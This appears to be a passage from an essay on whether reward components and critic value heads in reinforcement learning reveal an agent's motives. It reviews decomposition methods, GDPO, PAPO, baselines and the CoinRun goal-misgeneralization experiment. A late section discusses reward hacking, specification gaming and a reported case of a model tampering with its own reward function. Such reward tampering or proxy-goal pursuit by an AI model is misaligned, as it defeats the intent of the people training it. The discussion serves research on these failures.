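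## Can one division of the reward be shown to be the right one?

Every division of a reward has its own set of accurate value heads, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one division over another. A reason could instead come from the agent's preferences, the structure of its environment, the meaning the designer gave the components, or a training method that does more than add the components up.

### What preferences can settle

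Economists have long asked when a ranking of options amounts to a sum of separate scores, one for each attribute. Someone comparing jobs, for example, might score the salary and the holidays separately and add the two scores. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that such scores exist under these conditions:

- The ranking covers every pair of options and never goes round in a circle.
- The ranking is continuous, so a tiny change to an option never moves it past options that were clearly better or worse.
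- The attributes vary continuously, and every combination of their levels is possible.
- At least three attributes matter.
- Options that differ in only some attributes keep the same order whatever level of the other attributes they share. This is called preferential independence, and it must hold for every group of attributes.

The scores are also nearly unique. If summing the scores u_i reproduces a given ranking, any other scores for the same attributes whose sums reproduce it have the form a·u_i + b_i, with the same positive number a for every attribute. With only two attributes, the scores exist only under an extra condition, but they are just as unique.

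This seems to suit someone trying to read an agent's motives, because it derives separate scores from choices alone. It can also rule out some sets of attributes. If the delivery robot prefers to drive fast on empty streets and slowly on crowded ones, its ranking of speeds depends on the crowd, so adding a score for speed to a score for crowding cannot describe its preferences.

But the theorem takes the attributes as given. Suppose the robot delivers x kilograms of parcels to the north of the city and y to the south, where both amounts are positive, and ranks its days by the product xy. This ranking is additive in x and y, because log x + log y puts the days in the same order. It is also additive in the total, p = x + y, and the imbalance, q = x − y, because p² − q² = 4xy. The table compares two days, using logarithms to base 2.

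| Score | Day 1: x = 4, y = 4 | Day 2: x = 8, y = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| log x | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| log y | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| p² | 64 | 81 | −17 |
| −q² | 0 | −49 | 49 |
| Sum | 64 | 32 | 32 |

Under the first set of scores, the robot prefers day 1 because it cares about both districts, and the gain in the south outweighs the loss in the north. Under the second, it cares about the total but dislikes imbalance, so it is willing to deliver less overall to keep the districts even. Once a pair of attributes is chosen, only one set of scores fits the ranking, at least over a range where every combination is possible, such as p from 8 to 20 and q from 0 to 7. But the ranking gives no reason to choose one pair of attributes over the other.

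Choices between gambles provide more information, and they are relevant here because value heads predict averages over uncertain outcomes. Suppose the robot must choose between a coin toss over the days (10, 10) and (1, 1) and a coin toss over (10, 1) and (1, 10). If it maximizes the average of log x + log y, the two gambles are equally good. If it maximizes the average of xy, the first gamble is worth 50.5 and the second 10. Only x and y give an additive description of the robot's choices between gambles in the first case, and of the two pairs, only p and q give one in the second.

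A robot's choices between gambles can therefore settle this example, but they can't show which division of the same total reward is right. A robot that maximizes the average of x + y also maximizes the average of (0.875x + y) + 0.125x, so it makes the same choices under either division.

### Rewards that an agent can earn separately

The environment might favor one division even if the agent's preferences don't. Grimm and Singh, who pointed out how many uninteresting divisions there are, proposed looking for components that an agent can earn independently. Let π_j be the best policy for component j alone, and let U_i^(π_j) be the value of component i under that policy. Their method looks for the division that maximizes

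J = E[Σ_i U_i^(π_i) − Σ_(i≠j) U_i^(π_j)]

where E averages over starting states. The first sum rewards components that are worth pursuing. The second penalizes components that an agent collects while pursuing something else.

Suppose a robot gets reward only for deliveries, some in the north and some in the south. If it pursues deliveries in one district, it gets a reward of 10 from that district and 1 from the other. If it pursues deliveries in both, it gets 12, and if it wanders aimlessly, it gets 2.

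| Division | First sum | Second sum | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and south | 10 + 10 | 1 + 1 | 18 |
| Equal shares | 6 + 6 | 6 + 6 | 0 |
| Everything in the first component | 12 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 10 |

By this criterion, the geographical division is clearly better than separating parcels from the battery, because a robot that pursued only the parcel reward would have to stay charged and would collect much of the battery reward anyway.

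Grimm and Singh trained a network to divide each state's reward into shares that are never negative and add up to the whole. They first tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. With four components, the network gave each corner its own component. With three, it grouped the top two corners and kept the bottom two separate, and with two, it divided the grid into halves. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the best division never splits the reward of a single state. In three Atari video games, the learned divisions rarely split a state's reward much, scoring between 0.94 and 0.995 on a scale where 1 means no splitting.

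The criterion rejects equal shares, but it doesn't give a unique answer. Grimm and Singh chose the number of components themselves, trying 2, 3, 5 and 8 in the Atari games. In the symmetrical grid, a division into left and right halves must score the same as one into top and bottom halves. Training can also end in a poor division, and in one run all four corners ended up in a single component. They therefore ran the method four times and kept the division with the highest score.

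The Atari results also make it hard to treat the learned components as motives, because each component generally gave its reward in a different region of the screen. An agent may well be able to earn rewards on the left without earning those on the right, but that is a poor reason to think it has a separate motive for each side.

The method also rules out some strange divisions, because each component is a share of the total reward and must be zero wherever the total is zero. For example, on a street with no other reward, nobody can add a reward for passing red doors to one component and subtract it from another. For the same reason, the method misses a bonus and a penalty that occur together and cancel out.

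### Rewards that depend on few features

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD2*, instead wanted each component to depend on as little information about the state as possible. They also wanted no component to use only features that another component uses. Their example is a grid where the agent gets 2 for reaching a treasure and −2 for running into a moving monster. The relevant features are the positions of the agent, the treasure and the monster. In the table, f can be any function of the agent's position.

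| Division | Features of each component | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure reward; monster penalty | Agent, treasure; agent, monster | Best |
| Half the total; half the total | All; all | Rejected |
| The total; zero | All; none | Rejected |
| The total plus f; minus f | All; agent | Rejected |
| Treasure reward plus f; monster penalty minus f | Agent, treasure; agent, monster | Also best |

This criterion gives a good reason to reject the red doors, because they would add a feature to both components without explaining any of the total. But it can't rule out the last row. Lin and colleagues note that several divisions can be best, since swapping two components makes no difference. Under their definition, a division can also remain best after f is added to one component and subtracted from the other, because both already depend on the agent's position. If f is 10 on the left side of the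 grid, one component rewards being there and the other penalizes it.

In the experiment, the network was given only the total reward and the coordinates, and it learned the natural division. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster at the same time, the total reward was zero, but the network predicted 1.92 for the treasure and −1.84 for the monster. It probably didn't learn a large f because nothing in training pushed it to, not because of the criterion. The method also worked fairly well in Atari games. In UpNDown, where hitting a flag earns 3 and jumping on a car earns 2, one component predicted most of the reward for flags and the other most of the reward for cars.

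The answer also depends on which features describe the state. If they include the agent's distances to the treasure and the monster, each natural component needs only one distance, and adding f would bring in extra information, so the tie disappears. If the features are the sum and the difference of the treasure's and monster's coordinates, both natural components need every feature, and they fail the criterion. The environment is the same in each case, just as the robot's ranking was the same whether the attributes were x and y or p and q.

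Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, developed a related method to find the parts of a state that cause each reward. It trains a network to produce masks, which hide most of the state from each component's predictor. Training balances several aims:

- Sufficiency: what remains visible is enough to predict the reward.
- Sparsity: the masks hide as much as possible.
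- Orthogonality: the parts visible to different components share as little information as possible.
- Invariance: changes to irrelevant things, such as the scoreboard, have no effect on the features the network extracts.

The researchers tested it on Gopher, a game where a farmer earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for hitting a gopher. One version learned to divide the reward using only the total, and its masks picked out relevant objects such as the farmer and the gopher. A version trained without these aims sometimes focused on a passing bird. The researchers had to check by hand which learned component was the gopher reward.

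Lu and colleagues also tested how often the agent would choose the same action if it saw only the unmasked parts of the state. In Gopher, it did so 84.6% of the time with the sparsity and orthogonality aims and 79.9% without them. In Ms. Pac-Man, it did so 65.8% of the time with them and 88.2% without them, so there the aims hid information that mattered to the agent's choices. Rewards in Ms. Pac-Man depend on each other, since eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible, and they report that this made the components harder to predict.

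They conclude that the best balance between the aims may vary from task to task, so someone has to choose it. The word "causal" can also mislead, because showing that the gopher's position causes a reward doesn't show that the agent pursues that reward.

### What the designer meant

A designer who names components "parcels" and "safety" usually has good reasons. Deliveries and near misses are separate events with separate causes, and the designer may later want to change the reward for one without affecting the other. Dividing the reward this way also makes faults easier to find. If the robot starts taking risks near schools, an engineer can look at the safety head first. A head for seven-eighths of the parcel reward plus all the safety reward would be little help.

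But the name is a fact about the designer. Suppose two designers write the same total reward, but one records parcels and safety while the other records two mixtures of them, named "efficiency" and "service". If both train ordinary agents on the total, with no separate heads and the same random numbers, the agents will have identical networks. It would be very strange to say that their motives differed because of labels in files that neither agent uses. The labels could also be wrong. If the "safety" code actually measured the distance to parked cars, an agent trained on it would learn about parked cars.

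Designers sometimes build these judgements into the training method. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, sort a robot's reward components into tasks, such as reaching a goal, and regularisers, which encourage realistic movement or save energy. They write that this priority scheme "encodes designer intent". Their method uses these categories to change what the robot learns, so here the two designers could get different robots.

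### Training that does more than add

Munn and colleagues use a critic with one head per component. From each head they calculate a gradient, the direction in which to change the actor's network to earn more of that component. Two gradients conflict if they point more than 90 degrees apart. When a regulariser's gradient g_r conflicts with a task's gradient g_t, the method removes the part that works against the task:

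g_r ← g_r − (g_r·g_t / ‖g_t‖²) g_t

For example, let the task's gradient be (1, 0) and the regulariser's be (−2, 1). Their sum, (−1, 1), would make the robot worse at the task. The formula changes the regulariser's gradient to (0, 1), so the update becomes (1, 1). If the designer had recorded both as a single component, there would have been no conflict to correct, and the update would have been (−1, 1).

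The method beat ordinary PPO on 10 of 13 standard simulated robot tasks, with an average gain of 4.6% across all 13. The gain is the difference between the two scores divided by their average. The method tended to help more on tasks with more conflict. On two custom tasks, humanoid running and humanoid throwing with extra objectives, the average gain was 41.2%. When Munn and colleagues gave all components equal priority, the method did 17.3% worse than PPO on these two tasks. The sorting of components into tasks and regularisers therefore had a large effect on what these robots learned.

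Language-model training offers other examples. GRPO, the critic-free method that compares several answers to the same question, normally adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which controls how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loses information. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the answers' total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2.

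GDPO normalizes the rewards separately before adding them. If one answer wins on only one reward, the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71, but if it wins on both, they are −1.41 and 1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the questions in a batch, which preserves this two-to-one ratio. If the designer merged the two rewards into one, the ratio would disappear, although every answer's total would be the same. A change of units that doubles a component and halves its weight also leaves the total unchanged, but GDPO's normalization cancels only the doubling, so the component has half as much effect.

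A small model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy on a test of using software tools, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and followed the required format more often. Liu and colleagues also found that weights can be a poor guide to what a model learns. They rewarded a model for correct answers and for staying under a length limit. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often its answers to difficult competition problems exceeded the limit. The rate clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. The length reward was much easier to earn, so the model learned to earn it even when it counted for less.

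The division can also determine which words get the credit. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write database queries, with separate rewards for correct formatting, running without an error and returning the right result. For each reward, the model processes its own answer again with and without the information behind that reward, such as the database's error message. The words whose predicted probabilities change most get more of that reward's advantage. If a query names a table that doesn't exist, most of the penalty falls on that name and the columns the query selects, while the formatting keeps its credit. This raised average accuracy from 67.3% with GDPO to 68.6% for a smaller model, and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a larger one. If the rewards were combined into one, the method could assign only one pattern of credit.

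### Giving one component priority

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, depart furthest from simple addition. Their method, PAPO, has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Each has an advantage, A_pri and A_aux, and a number α sets the strength of the auxiliary reward. If the advantages have the same sign, PAPO adds them as usual, giving A_pri + αA_aux. If they have opposite signs, it uses

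A_pri × [1 − tanh(α|A_aux| / |A_pri|)]

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so a conflicting auxiliary reward can shrink the primary advantage almost to nothing but can never reverse its sign.

With α = 1, two answers whose advantages have the same sum get very different treatment:

| Correctness advantage | Brevity advantage | Sum | PAPO |
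|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −2 | 0.005 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −2 |

The first answer is better than average for correctness but much too long. Adding the advantages would discourage it as strongly as the second answer, which is worse than average for both correctness and length. PAPO leaves the first answer almost neutral. If brevity were the primary reward, the same answer would get −3 × [1 − tanh(1/3)], or about −2.04. A final step then subtracts the average from these figures and rescales them. This can change an advantage's sign, but it always keeps answers with a positive primary advantage above those with a negative one.

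PAPO also works with PPO. In that version, the critic has one head for each reward, and PAPO combines the advantages at every word. Yuan and colleagues train each head to predict only its own reward and apply the formula only when they update the actor. The heads can therefore be accurate even though the actor doesn't learn from their sum.

An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4% on mathematics tests before this training. Ordinary PPO with added rewards reduced its accuracy to 43.6%, while PAPO raised it to 56.6% and also kept more answers within the length limit. In a separate comparison, most of the gain came from PAPO's formula for combining the rewards. Giving the critic two heads raised accuracy only from 54.5% to 55.7%, and adding the formula raised it to 61.1%.

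### Causes or motives?

With methods like these, two designers who divide the same total reward differently may get agents that behave differently, so the components are among the causes of the policy. That is a better reason to take a division seriously than the names the designer gave the components.

Even so, these methods don't single out one division, because two divisions with very different heads can produce the same agent. If the designer adds a potential-based shaping reward to correctness and subtracts it from brevity, both exact heads change but the advantages don't, as with any such shaping. PAPO with PPO and Munn and colleagues' method therefore each train the actor exactly as before.

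Whether a cause of the policy is also a motive depends on the theory of desire. If desires are whatever drives reward-based learning, there is a good case that correctness and brevity are two separate desires, because each drives learning in its own way. On the action-based theory, motives depend on what the agent is disposed to do now, and its training history doesn't settle that. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given state is the best policy under a single undivided reward that gives 1 for that action and 0 for anything else. Training on that reward could produce a second agent that behaves identically to the first in every situation but never had separate reward components. On the action-based theory, there would be little reason to attribute different motives to the two agents.

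A defender of the components could reply that such a reward is contrived, and that "correctness first, then brevity" is a much better summary of what the PAPO model learned. That summary may also lead us to expect longer answers when an unfamiliar problem needs them. If the model writes them, that is evidence about its motives, but the evidence comes from its behaviour, not from its value heads or the formula used to train it.

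The case for separate motives is stronger when an agent uses the components separately to choose its actions. Suppose the delivery robot rejects any route with a safety value below 2 and then picks the highest total among the rest. At the original junction, the safety head gives 1 for route A and 4 for route B, so the robot takes B. Under the half-turn division, the second head gives 17 for A and 13.33 for B, so both routes pass the same test and the robot takes A. Safety has a separate role in this robot's choices, and anyone who merged it with the other components would predict the wrong route.

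## Does a separately trained policy pursue what its critic's heads value?

A robot that rejects any route with a low safety value uses its safety head each time it chooses a route. Most actors use no value heads when they act, because the critic is used only during training. Whether such an actor pursues what the heads value depends partly on how the critic was used to train it, and in some methods the critic's predictions have little effect on what the actor learns to do.

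### From heads to actions

The link is tightest in a Q-learner such as drQ, whose summed heads determine every choice.

In SAC-D, MacGlashan and colleagues train the actor by differentiating the critic, so it learns from the slope of the summed heads. If a is the action that an actor with network weights θ proposes, the update (leaving out the bonus for varied actions) follows

Σ_i w_i ∇_a Q_i(s,a) · ∂a/∂θ

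The actor's update depends on the heads only through their slopes, ∇_a Q_i. In the earlier example, the robot's parcel head predicted 6 − (a − 2)² at speed a and its safety head predicted 5 − 3(a − 1)², so the best speed was 1.25 metres per second. If the safety head overestimates by 100 at every speed, the actor still learns to drive at 1.25 metres per second. If the safety head gets the slope wrong, predicting 5 − (a − 1)², the actor learns to drive at 1.5 metres per second.

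A head can also be accurate and still have a bad slope. Adding a ripple of 0.01 × sin(1000a) to a head never changes its prediction by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) notes more generally that a critic with a small prediction error can still guide its actor badly, and proposes training the critic's slopes directly.

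PPO links the actor to its critic more loosely. The actor tries actions, collects rewards and becomes more likely to repeat actions that did better than the critic predicted. This prediction is called a baseline.

GRPO has no critic and instead uses the average return of a group of answers as its baseline (*Follow the Winners*, 2026). One attraction is that this avoids training a critic, which in PPO is commonly about as large as the language model itself (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 showed that this approach can produce strong mathematical reasoning. An engineer could train value heads for such a model afterwards, but even if they predicted its rewards perfectly, they would have played no part in training it.

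Finally, an agent that searches ahead can keep its critic and use it to rate possible futures while it acts.

| Agent | Role of the heads in training | Role of the heads in acting |
|---|---|---|
| drQ | Their total picks the actions the agent tries | Their total picks the action |
| SAC-D | The slope of their total directs the actor | None |
| PPO | Their total is a baseline, and sometimes part of the estimated return | None |
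| PPO with search added | As in PPO | They rate possible continuations |
| GRPO | No heads | No heads |

### Why a baseline can be wrong

PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. After the agent takes action a in state s, these methods adjust the policy's weights in the direction

∇_θ log π(a|s) × (return − b(s))

The first factor is the direction that makes action a more likely. The second is positive if the return was above the baseline b(s) and negative if it was below. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action.

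Subtracting b(s) has no effect on the average update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the proof line by line:

1. The baseline's average contribution, apart from its minus sign, is Σ_a π(a|s) ∇_θ log π(a|s) b(s).
2. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇_θ log π = ∇_θ π / π, so the two factors of π cancel, leaving Σ_a ∇_θ π(a|s) b(s).
3. Since b(s) is the same for every action, it can move outside the sum: b(s) Σ_a ∇_θ π(a|s).
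4. The sum of the gradients is the gradient of the sum: b(s) ∇_θ Σ_a π(a|s).
5. The probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

Suppose the delivery robot takes routes A and B equally often, and a single number θ sets its log-odds of taking A. Then ∇_θ log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The return is 27 for A and 26 for B. The table gives the resulting change in θ, before scaling by the step size, for three baselines.

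| Baseline | Change after taking A | Change after taking B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | −13 | 0.25 |
| 26.5 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | −486.5 | 487 | 0.25 |

The robot learns to prefer A at the same average rate with all three baselines, and with the correct one it learns without noise. With a baseline of 1,000, taking A once makes the robot much less likely to take it again, and only the average update over many trips makes A more likely.

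In a critic with several heads, the baseline is their weighted sum, so the average update is the same whether the heads are accurate, have their predictions swapped, or all output zero. The actor learns from the rewards it collects, and the heads only affect how noisy its updates are. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove a more general version of this result, in which the baseline can depend on everything that happened before the action.

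Real training uses limited batches, so the noise matters. Li and colleagues found that PPO critics' predictions vary too little within a solution, and they point out that a critic's errors can change the update from a given batch. PPO also limits how much one batch can change an action's probability, and whether the limit applies depends partly on the sign of the advantage. A bad baseline can flip that sign, as it did for route A above. The proof therefore covers the average of a plain policy-gradient step, not every step PPO takes.

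Their results show how much an actor can learn with a poor critic and how much a better critic helps. Their training settings make the critic purely a baseline. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.95% | 23.58% |
| PPO with the usual, flat critic | 37.60% | 48.50% |
| GRPO, with no critic | 39.26% | 47.91% |
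| PPO with the improved critic | 45.57% | 50.51% |

The smaller model more than doubled its accuracy with the flat critic, but it did slightly better with none.

Other measurements also show that critics for language models often contain little that an actor could copy. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) gave a PPO critic five possible next steps in a solution and checked whether it assigned the highest value to the best one. For most of training it did little better than chance, although its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. *Hista and Numca* (2026) tested critics on unseen problems and found them no better than the group average that GRPO uses.

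If a critic mainly reduces noise, larger batches should make it less useful, because averaging also reduces noise. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO with GRPO at different batch sizes and found this pattern in some control tasks. In the simplest settings of Pendulum and HalfCheetah, two standard simulations, GRPO overtook PPO at batch sizes of only 4 and 16. In HalfCheetah's most complex setting, PPO matched or beat GRPO even at the largest batch size tested.

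### When the critic's errors reach the actor

So far the return has been the reward the agent actually collected. Many agents instead use bootstrapping, which replaces part of that return with the critic's prediction for a later state. The critic then contributes to both the return and the baseline, so its errors are no longer guaranteed to average out.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method introduced by Schulman and colleagues, controls how much bootstrapping there is. It starts from the one-step surprise

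δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

which compares the critic's prediction with the next reward plus the next prediction. The advantage is a weighted sum of the surprises that follow an action:

Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, every prediction after the first cancels, leaving the actual return minus V(s_t), so the critic is only a baseline. With λ = 0, only δ_t remains, and everything after the next reward comes from the critic. Schulman and colleagues show that λ = 1 adds no bias however wrong the critic is, while a lower λ adds bias if the critic is inaccurate. They prefer lower values because the estimates are less noisy.

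The difference is large for language models that receive a reward only at the end. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on one such model, gives every surprise except the last as the critic's next prediction minus its current one. With λ = 0, the critic alone would determine whether training encourages each word except the last.

Suppose there is no discounting, route A leads to a street truly worth 27, and route B leads to one truly worth 26 that the critic rates at 31. With λ = 1, the average change in θ is 0.25 as before, so the robot learns to prefer A. With λ = 0, the average change is 0.25 × (27 − 31) = −1, so the robot learns to prefer B.

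With λ = 0.95, an error in the next prediction has a weight of only 1 − λ = 0.05. An error of 5 therefore raises B's advantage by 0.25, which is too little to overcome A's lead of 1. But if the critic overrates every place along the next 20 steps of route B by 5, the errors add up to 5 × (1 − 0.95^20), or about 3.2, and the robot learns to prefer B.

*SeeUPO* (2026) gives a general limit on the error in the advantage. It is the critic's largest error multiplied by

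(1 + γ − 2γλ)/(1 − γλ)

This factor equals 1 + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). The 1 comes from the baseline, V(s_t), which doesn't change the actor's expected update. The second term comes from predictions about later states, which can change the direction of that update. This term falls from γ to zero as λ rises from 0 to 1.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes such a case in a small four-room world. Around the 50th round of training, a PPO critic began to overestimate the value of places along the left wall. By the 60th, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom room, and it still performed poorly in one room at the end of training. Overestimation was lower with a method that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it, and that method found the best policy.

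Even with bootstrapping, ordinary PPO uses only the sum of the heads. If the parcel head's and safety head's predictions were swapped, the actor would learn exactly the same things, provided the two components had equal weights. It matters which head is wrong when a method treats the components separately. In the method by Munn and colleagues, for example, an error in one head can affect whether two components' gradients seem to conflict.

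The critic can also influence the actor less directly, because the two often share network layers and training the critic then changes the features the actor uses. Training a critic to predict safety may cause the shared layers to represent pedestrians, and the actor can use that information for any purpose, including getting past pedestrians faster. Shared features are therefore weak evidence of what an actor pursues, though they may explain what it can detect.

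### What happens to the critic after training

A PPO-trained language model normally writes its answers without its critic. The same is true of diffusion language models trained with CAPR (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), which start from a fully masked text and fill in many words in parallel. During training, a value head estimates an advantage for each block of words from a summary of how the text is forming. CAPR turns these estimates into positive weights that average 1 and uses them to adjust the single advantage GRPO would give the whole answer.

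For example, if an answer has a GRPO advantage of 1 and a block's weight is 2, an even blend of the two methods gives that block 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. A block with a weight of 0.5 gets 0.75. The value head can therefore change how much credit a block receives, but it can't make a good answer count as a bad one. Khandelwal and Gupta remove the head after training. Without it, one of their models solves 93.0% of small Sudoku puzzles, up from 6.7%.

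Some systems still use the critic after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes PPO-MCTS, which combines a PPO-trained language model with tree search. Before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), it explores a tree of possible continuations. The policy suggests which ones to try, and the critic's ratings of the resulting texts guide the rest of the search. The same policy and critic can therefore form an agent whose choices depend on the value head or one whose choices don't. Byrnes's argument for reading value heads concerns the first kind of agent, which uses its values while it plans.

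A critic can also supply the reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) freezes a trained critic and rewards a language model for answers the critic rates highly. With the critic's exact scores as the reward, a 4-billion-parameter model became more accurate at mathematics than one trained by ordinary PPO with correct answers. With the scores reduced to pass or fail, it matched ordinary PPO and trained more stably. In this setup, the critic's values direct the actor's learning, including any mistakes in them. If a parcel head that also overvalued red doors supplied a robot's reward, training would encourage the robot to seek out red doors.

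### The coin and the wall

Langosco and colleagues' experiment with the video game CoinRun provides the most direct comparison of what an actor pursues with what its critic values. The researchers trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and in training the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

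Even an agent that ignores a randomly placed coin will sometimes run into it by accident. The real agent missed the coin somewhat less often than the rate calculated for an agent that couldn't see it, so the coin may have had a small effect on its behaviour.

Agents trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels were much more likely to go for the coin, and higher percentages helped further. The original agent could evidently have learned to pursue the coin, but its training had given it almost no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

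Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic valued by showing it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic gave much higher values to images from the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also measured which parts of an image most affected the critic's output and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though they caution that the coin may still have had some effect.

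So far the actor and the critic seem to agree, since both favour the end of the level over the coin. To test this agreement, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In a typical run, the critic's value was highest just before the wall, so an actor that pursued what the critic valued would stop there or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

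The reward was for the coin, the critic valued the place beside the wall, and the actor moved right. Someone reading motives from the value head would have got the agent's goal wrong, even after discovering that the critic's estimates did not depend on the coin. The researchers describe the actor as having learned "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", where a proxy is something that correlated with reward in training.

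In this experiment, the critic could redirect the actor as well as serve as a baseline. With the researchers' settings, γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, the part of SeeUPO's factor that can redirect the actor is 0.98, close to its maximum. But the coin, the wall and the right-hand end were all in the same place in training. An actor that headed for the wall and one that always moved right would have received the same rewards and advantages, so the critic's predictions could not favour one over the other. Bootstrapping can pass on the critic's value estimates for situations that come up in training, but it doesn't determine how the actor will behave in new ones. The same applies to an actor trained through a critic's slopes, as in SAC-D.

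The high value beside the wall may just be a prediction that a coin is about to appear, as one always had before, and not a sign that the critic valued the wall itself. This reading supports the same conclusion, because a prediction of reward is then a poor guide to where the actor will go. The actor may also have had no goal and moved right out of habit. The experiment can't rule this out, because the actor received one image at a time and had no memory.

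A more important limitation for studying several motives is that only the coin earned a reward, so the critic had a single head. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with a head for each reward component, or with a large language model. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measured how well agents in a maze game did at a proxy goal, such as reaching a corner, but this tests the policy, not its critic. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trained one actor with a many-headed critic, but each head predicted returns for a different version of the environment, such as a pole-balancing task with weak or strong gravity. The separate heads improved learning, but the experiments didn't examine what the actor pursued.

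CoinRun is therefore a clear counterexample to the assumption that an actor always pursues what its critic values. It doesn't show how often actors pursue something else, or whether extra heads would make this more or less likely.

### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent's network by strengthening whatever computations led to it. On this view, the trained agent may not care about reward, and the reward function may not describe the agent's values. Turner predicted that deep reinforcement learning agents would not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and as their main goal.

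The prediction concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which the actor doesn't normally receive the reward or the critic's output as an input. The training procedure uses both to calculate an advantage, then uses the advantage to adjust the actor's weights. An actor can learn to deliver parcels this way without internally representing the parcel reward or the head that predicts it.

Language models have since become known for "reward hacking", such as writing code that passes a test without doing the job, and some readers took this as evidence against the essay. In a later post, Turner replies that the term covers two behaviors. In specification gaming, an AI earns high reward by completing a task in an unintended way. In reward optimization, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the code that calculates it. Turner's claim was about reward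 optimization, and he considers nearly all observed cases to be specification gaming. He cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner also withdraws his 2022 argument that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training to become an agent's main goal, when the agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. Language models have already read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He would count a model as a counterexample if, among other things, it reliably chose getting reward without completing the task over completing it without reward.

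Critics of the essay argue that its argument may not hold for more capable agents. If an agent understands its situation well, a policy of doing whatever earns reward should score at least as well as one of doing the task, and better wherever the two differ, so training may favour the first policy. Another reply is that the argument doesn't apply to agents that plan. An agent that predicts the reward from each option and picks the highest is optimizing predicted reward by design. Meta-learned agents, which practise on many tasks and learn to work out each new one from the rewards they receive, may be another exception, because they need to keep track of reward.

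There is a case for reading a planning agent's motives from its value heads, at least when the planner uses the heads to compare its options, as in PPO-MCTS. The heads' predictions then directly affect each choice. A meta-learned agent, by contrast, could track the rewards it receives without using its critic's predictions.

The argument about capable agents gives less support. Suppose a language model trained by PPO came to seek reward. It would act on its own understanding of reward, which might come from text it was trained on or from patterns in its training, and which needn't match the critic's predictions. It might represent reward as one overall score, even if its critic had separate heads for correctness and brevity. Those heads could accurately predict how much of each reward the model would earn without being the source of its goal.

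## Which motives can the heads not express?

Coverage requires the components to include everything the policy pursues. It failed in CoinRun, where the actor moved right but no component recorded movement to the right. Recording another signal can sometimes fix such a failure, but some goals cannot be expressed as a sum of heads, however many the agent has.

### What reweighting can reach

Suppose someone with m value heads tries to describe all of an agent's motives by stating how much it cares about each component. The description ranks policies by

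J_w(π) = Σ w_i J_i(π)

Here J_i(π) is the expected return from component i when the agent follows π from the start. The weights w_i can be any numbers, including negative ones, but the m signals are fixed. If two policies have the same expected return from every component, they score the same under all weights.

For example, a route along a canal and a route along a main road might have identical returns for parcels, safety and battery. If the delivery robot has a motive to be near water, it takes the canal, but no weights on its three heads can describe that preference.

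A motive doesn't have to match a weighted sum exactly, because rewards that look different can rank all policies in the same order. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), this happens only if the rewards differ by a positive scale factor, by potential-based shaping, or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Let U(s,a) and R_i(s,a) be rewards averaged over those results. If every state can be reached, the heads can express a motive U exactly when some weights and some potential Φ give

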